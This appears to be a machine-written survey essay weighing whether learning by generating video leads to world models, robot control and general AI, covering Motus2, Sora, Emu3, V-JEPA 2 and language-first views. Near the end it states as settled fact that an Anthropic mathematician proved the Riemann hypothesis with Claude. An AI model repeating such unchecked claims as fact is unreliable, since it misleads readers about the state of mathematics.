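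The team started with about 130,000 hours of first-person recordings of people using their hands, about 112,500 from single cameras and the rest from stereo cameras. The model learned first from video alone, then from stereo video together with the wearer's hand movements. Next, it trained on more than 100 hours of further data, including robot trajectories and tens of hours of people working in sensor gloves. Finally, the team fine-tuned each version on the test tasks, which included screwing in a light bulb and putting a phone in a box.

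Without the first-person data, Wan failed all 100 trials, even after the same fine-tuning. This counts against the idea that a general video generator already has what a robot needs, though Wan's training data may simply have included too few close-up views of hands. That explanation has some support, since π0.5, a model built specifically for robot control, also failed every trial. First-person pretraining raised the success rate to 51%. But Bi and colleagues report no result for a model that had completed only the video stage, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the video and how much from the recorded hand movements.

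The 100-odd hours of robot-domain data added another 33 points, though they amounted to less than a thousandth of the first-person recordings. This result fits the expectation behind Zhu's five-level roadmap that a model well trained on video will need little robot data. It fits much less well with the claim that video is enough, because a small amount of the right action data made such a large difference. On two tasks that depend on careful contact, adding touch sensors also raised successes from 24 to 29 out of 40.

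Bi and colleagues also tested the world model more directly by having the robot use the model's predictions to plan. Over 40 trials, planning raised the number of successes from 26 to 27. Using predicted outcomes to retrain the robot's behaviour raised it to 29, and doing both raised it to 30. These differences could be due to chance. Motus2 is much better at handling objects than the video model it started from, but there is so far little evidence that its predictions are the reason.

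## How others in China and the West judge the video route

Most of the researchers and companies in this debate accept that a model can learn something about the physical world from recorded video. Within both China and the West, they disagree about whether generating video is a good way to learn it, whether the resulting model can predict the effects of actions, and how much this would contribute to general AI.

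### Video generation as the main route

OpenAI made the broadest claims. When it showed Sora in February 2024, it called the system a foundation for models that understand and simulate the real world, and said it believed this ability would be an important milestone towards general AI. This was a forecast about Sora's successors, since OpenAI listed Sora's physical failures in the same announcement. Someone might bite a cookie without leaving a mark, and a plastic chair dug out of the desert didn't behave like a solid object.

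Bill Peebles, then head of the Sora team, argued for the video route by analogy with language models in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, after Sora 2 came out in September 2025. He said that a model has to represent how the world works to predict the next word well, and has to do so more directly to predict video. Video carries less "intelligence per bit" than text, he said, but there is so much of it that developers are unlikely to run out.

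Peebles's best example was a missed free throw. In Sora 2's videos, the ball usually bounces off the backboard, even if the user wanted it to go in. That is an improvement, but basketball footage is full of missed shots, so a model that imitates familiar clips would also get this right. A test with unfamiliar speeds, like the one Kang and colleagues used, would be needed to tell whether Sora 2 had learned a rule.

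Peebles said it wouldn't be surprising if video alone were enough to build a general-purpose world simulator, though some physical agency would probably help. A simulator good enough for biology experiments would need another jump in quality. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) makes a more modest claim about general AI than the 2024 announcement did. OpenAI expects world simulation to be critical for training AI models that understand the physical world, which makes the video model a tool for building other systems.

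Runway, a New York video-generation company, was more cautious at first. Its December 2023 post *Introducing General World Models* called its generator Gen-2 a very early and limited world model that had picked up some understanding of motion but struggled with complex movements. Two years later Runway released GWM-1, which generates video frame by frame and responds to camera movements or robot commands. Adding these inputs partly addresses the objection that a text-to-video model can't predict the effects of actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictions are accurate.

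The Chinese start-up Sand.ai, led by Cao Yue, built a model that generates video in short chunks, each based on the ones before. *MAGI-1* (2025), its technical report, calls the model a world model for this reason. Unlike in Vidu, later events can't influence earlier ones, so the model meets Baidu's causality condition. Its interactivity is crude, because users can change the text instruction from one chunk to the next but can't enter a precise action.

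### What the closure of Sora counts against

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app and the model's API. Its reasons were focus and growing demand for computing power. OpenAI said in a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) that the Sora researchers would continue to work on world simulation for robots. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), downloads had fallen 45% by January, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney fell through with the closure.

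None of this is evidence about what video models learn, because a model could be an excellent simulator and still cost too much to run as an entertainment app. OpenAI also hadn't given up on the technology. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October OpenAI was negotiating to let a film-making start-up co-founded by Peebles adapt Sora.

More importantly, in November OpenAI dissolved the robotics team that had grown out of its world-simulation group and moved the researchers into its main research organization. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports the company's explanation that its researchers had assumed at the start of the year that building on models such as Sora was the best way forward in robotics. Since then, it said, general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra had proved able to control robots directly. 宋 (2026), in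 *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, writes that OpenAI skipped the step in which a video model would acquire physical intuition and the team would transfer it to a robot controller.

A test by Nvidia researchers in October gives this explanation some support. They had GPT-6 Astra carry out simulated object-handling tasks without fine-tuning it for robots. According to 宋, it succeeded on 74.8% of them, compared with 51% for the best specialized system. The top score depended on running Astra inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which kept track of earlier steps. When Astra produced the actions directly, it scored 66.3%.

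The test involved no physical robots, and Radar Digital reports in *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) that the study also found problems with response time and computing cost. A robot losing its grip on a cup can't wait long for a data centre to respond. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, O’Shei (2026) reports a further objection from Russ Tedrake of MIT, that companies working on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce. Robotics practitioners similarly told 宋 that language models help but don't replace models built for robots.

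So the closure in March counts against the product, while the reorganization in November counts against the idea that robots need a video generator as an intermediate step. The reorganization doesn't show that video is useless, because Shao describes the general models as built for language, code and vision, so visual data may have contributed to Astra's score. OpenAI also had financial reasons to merge teams, including a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter and a possible stock-market listing.

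### Multimodal models with video as one ingredient

Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the path to general AI has been found, but it isn't video generation as such. It is next-token prediction, the method behind language models, applied to every kind of data. The academy's Emu3 model, published in *Nature* in February 2026, converts text, images and video into discrete codes, or tokens, and learns to continue the sequence:

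$$p(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1}).$$

A token $u_i$ can stand for part of a word, a piece of a video frame or, in a later version, a robot's movement. If the tokens for a push come before those for the next frame, the model predicts what follows from the push. In an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang said the robot version matched specialized systems on CALVIN, a test of long sequences of robot tasks. Huang also said that with more scale its successor, Emu3.5, began to predict physical dynamics, which is the regularities claim made for a different training method.

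Huang argues that diffusion produces realistic pictures without focusing on the relationships between the objects in them. Peebles holds nearly the opposite view. In Sora, every patch of video can exchange information with every other patch, and Peebles credits this for object permanence, the continued existence of hidden objects. Peebles is more convincing on this point, because both kinds of model can use transformers, which are designed to relate distant parts of their input. Huang's method has a different advantage because it fits text, video and actions into one sequence with a single training objective.

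Huang doesn't think internet video is enough for a world model. Present training data contains little information about whether a wall is wood, glass or concrete, and Huang wants to add scientific measurements, down to the behaviour of molecules. One difficulty is that a believer in scaling can blame any failure on missing data. Huang answers that results come before theory, as with the Wright brothers, who flew before anyone fully understood aerodynamics. But a video model with the wrong rule may not fail as visibly as an aeroplane that can't fly.

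Huang also says that general AI, meaning the ability to do a wide variety of tasks, already exists to some extent in today's large models. By that definition, video generation can't be necessary for general AI, because models trained mainly on language achieved it first.

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, comes closer to the world-model claim. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the video generator Veo 3 had surprised him. He had expected that a system would need to act in the world to grasp everyday physics, yet Veo seemed to have learned a good deal by watching. The following month, Google DeepMind released Genie 3, which generates a scene that a user can move around in, at 24 frames per second, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. The company made the weak form of the general-AI claim, calling world models a stepping stone to general AI because they could supply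 endless practice environments for other AI systems. However, Genie 3 allowed only a limited range of actions, and an AI system that practises in a simulator with faulty physics will learn the faults too.

Several Chinese researchers make a broader case for multimodal models. Lin Dahua, chief scientist of the AI company SenseTime, argues that language only describes the world, so general AI must also take in images, video, sound and spatial signals. SenseTime, summarizing Lin's article, adds that a model trained on all of these from the start relates them more deeply than a language model with vision added later. This supports training on video, but a model can learn to interpret video without generating any. Jiang Daxin, chief executive of the start-up StepFun, made a case for generation in 2025, arguing that it belongs in the same model as understanding because producing something is the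 test of having understood it. The physics experiments weaken this argument, since some models produced convincing videos without having learned the physical rule.

At a forum in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, described in 智东西's *WAIC五位首席科学家交锋* (2026), Lin asked four other scientists to choose between language and the world. Zhao Deli, chief scientist of Alibaba's DAMO Academy, gave the strongest defence of video. Zhao said that language models compress knowledge and video generators compress human behaviour, so both can learn intelligence. Zhao pointed out that cheetahs learn to hunt without language, but added that they learn by interacting with their surroundings and getting feedback. A recording offers neither interaction nor feedback. Liu Ziwei of Nanyang Technological University, who also favours multimodal models, noted that most online video is also fairly static and rarely records long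 tasks, such as a day's housework, from beginning to end.

### Predicting abstract states or 3D space

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants machines to learn from video but not by generating it. Days after Sora appeared in February 2024, LeCun wrote on X that generating pixels was a wasteful way to model the world for action and was bound to fail. LeCun had set out the alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In simplified form, a pixel predictor $g$ and an abstract predictor $P$ minimize different errors:

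$$\lVert x_{t+1}-g(x_t,a_t)\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert E(x_{t+1})-P(E(x_t),a_t)\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the current frame, $a_t$ is the action, and $E$ is an encoder that reduces a frame to a short summary. A model that predicts pixels has to account for every reflection on a moving cup, while an abstract predictor can ignore the reflections and keep track of where the cup is.

Pixel error is also a problem when the future is uncertain. If a cup is equally likely to fall left or right, the single prediction with the lowest pixel error is a blurred average of the two outcomes. Diffusion models largely avoid this by drawing one possible outcome at random, so this objection doesn't work against Sora or Vidu, though the one about wasted effort still does.

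The abstract method has weaknesses too. If the encoder gives every frame the same summary, every prediction is correct but useless, so researchers need extra measures to prevent this. The method also produces no picture for a person to check, and the encoder might discard something important, such as a crack in the cup.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), by a Meta team that included LeCun, showed that the idea can work. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and the team then trained an action-predicting version on about 62 hours of robot recordings. That version planned simple grasping and moving tasks for robot arms in laboratories it had not seen. It took about 16 seconds to choose an action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that used Nvidia's video-generating model Cosmos. These results are good evidence that robots can do simple tasks without predicting pixels.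 But the model learned mainly from ordinary video, so the results also support the view, shared by Zhu Jun, that learning from video can greatly reduce the amount of robot data needed.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, objects to how video models represent space. In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she argued that current models turn visual input into one- or two-dimensional sequences, which makes it needlessly hard to count the chairs in a short video or remember what a room looked like an hour ago. World Labs' product Marble builds 3D scenes that persist when the user looks away. If a cup has a fixed position in a 3D scene, the system doesn't have to recompute that position each time the camera returns.

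Objects in a persistent scene don't necessarily move correctly, though. A 3D model of a table records its shape but not how slippery it is. Li's definition of a world model includes predicting what happens after an action, so geometry alone isn't enough. World Labs also hasn't committed to explicit 3D models alone. In October 2025 it showed RTFM, which generates frames directly without building one.

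### Putting language first

Qiu Xipeng, a professor at Fudan University, argued for language in the Shanghai debate. Qiu thinks that intelligence still depends on language and that the main task is to align other kinds of data with it. In Qiu's view, models most lack a grasp of complicated real situations, and more pictures and videos alone won't supply it. Qiu proposed pushing coding models and AI agents as far as they will go, then letting them design future multimodal models.

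Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has reportedly ruled out pursuing video generation and world models. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌, Liang compared mathematics and code to Go, as closed systems where answers can be checked and a model might reach high intelligence by teaching itself. But Liang added that multimodal learning in the real world might be necessary for general AI. That view is consistent with declining to build a video generator, because a company can leave the work to others or use visual data in a different way. DeepSeek has also shown some interest in the physical world. It has put about 141 million yuan into the stock-market listing of the robot maker Unitree, according to 宋.

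A recent result in mathematics has strengthened the case for language. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language-centred model, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. No video generator has done anything comparable, which makes it very hard to argue that advanced reasoning has to come from learning to generate video.

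The usual reply, which has a lot of merit, is that acting in the physical world is a different problem. A computer can check a proof far faster than a robot can try a new grip, and without the risk of breaking anything. Zhang Xiangyu, StepFun's chief scientist, made a related point in Shanghai, saying that language models look more successful because people have already collected and cleaned the text, which is dense with information, while visual data is sparse and much harder to learn from by imitation. Zhang thinks the choice between language and vision matters less than finding a way for models to keep learning from experience, and observed that a coding agent, unlike an intern, hardly improves on the job.

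But the reply defends only part of the case for the video route. If general AI means being able to do most intellectual tasks, proving theorems counts towards it and catching a falling cup may not. Under that definition, someone who says that physical action is a separate problem gives up the claim that general AI requires video generation. The claim could still hold if general AI must also include physical skill, but then GPT-6 Astra's scores on simulated robot tasks count against it. Those scores are weaker evidence than the Riemann proof, because a computer has checked every step of the proof, while success in simulation doesn't guarantee success with a real robot.

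| Person or company | Date | Regularities claim | World-model claim | General-AI claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jiayu | 2024 | Not made in reported remarks | Not made in reported remarks | Not made in reported remarks |
| OpenAI's Sora team | 2024–25 | Yes | Yes, with further progress | Video as a milestone or training tool |
| OpenAI after the reorganization | Nov 2026 | Not withdrawn | No longer the planned route to robots | General-purpose models first |
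| Runway | 2023–25 | Yes, in a limited form | Yes, with actions added | Not central to its case |
| Sand.ai (Cao Yue) | 2025 | Not central to its case | Yes | Not central to its case |
| Demis Hassabis | 2025 | Yes | Yes, if interactive | One contribution |
| Huang Tiejun | 2026 | Yes, by next-token prediction | Needs more than internet data | Next-token prediction is the route |
| Zhao Deli | July 2026 | Broadly yes | Needs causality and action | Multimodal models are the basis |
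| Lin Dahua, Jiang Daxin | Jiang 2025 | Not central to their case | One part of a wider programme | Multimodal models are necessary |
| Yann LeCun | 2022–25 | Learn from video, but not by generating it | No, predict abstract states | No |
| Fei-Fei Li | 2025 | Not central to her case | Needs a better representation of space | Spatial intelligence is necessary |
| Qiu Xipeng | July 2026 | Doubtful | Not the priority | Language first |
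| Liang Wenfeng | 2024 and later | No known position | Reportedly not pursuing it | Language, mathematics and code first; multimodal learning may be needed |
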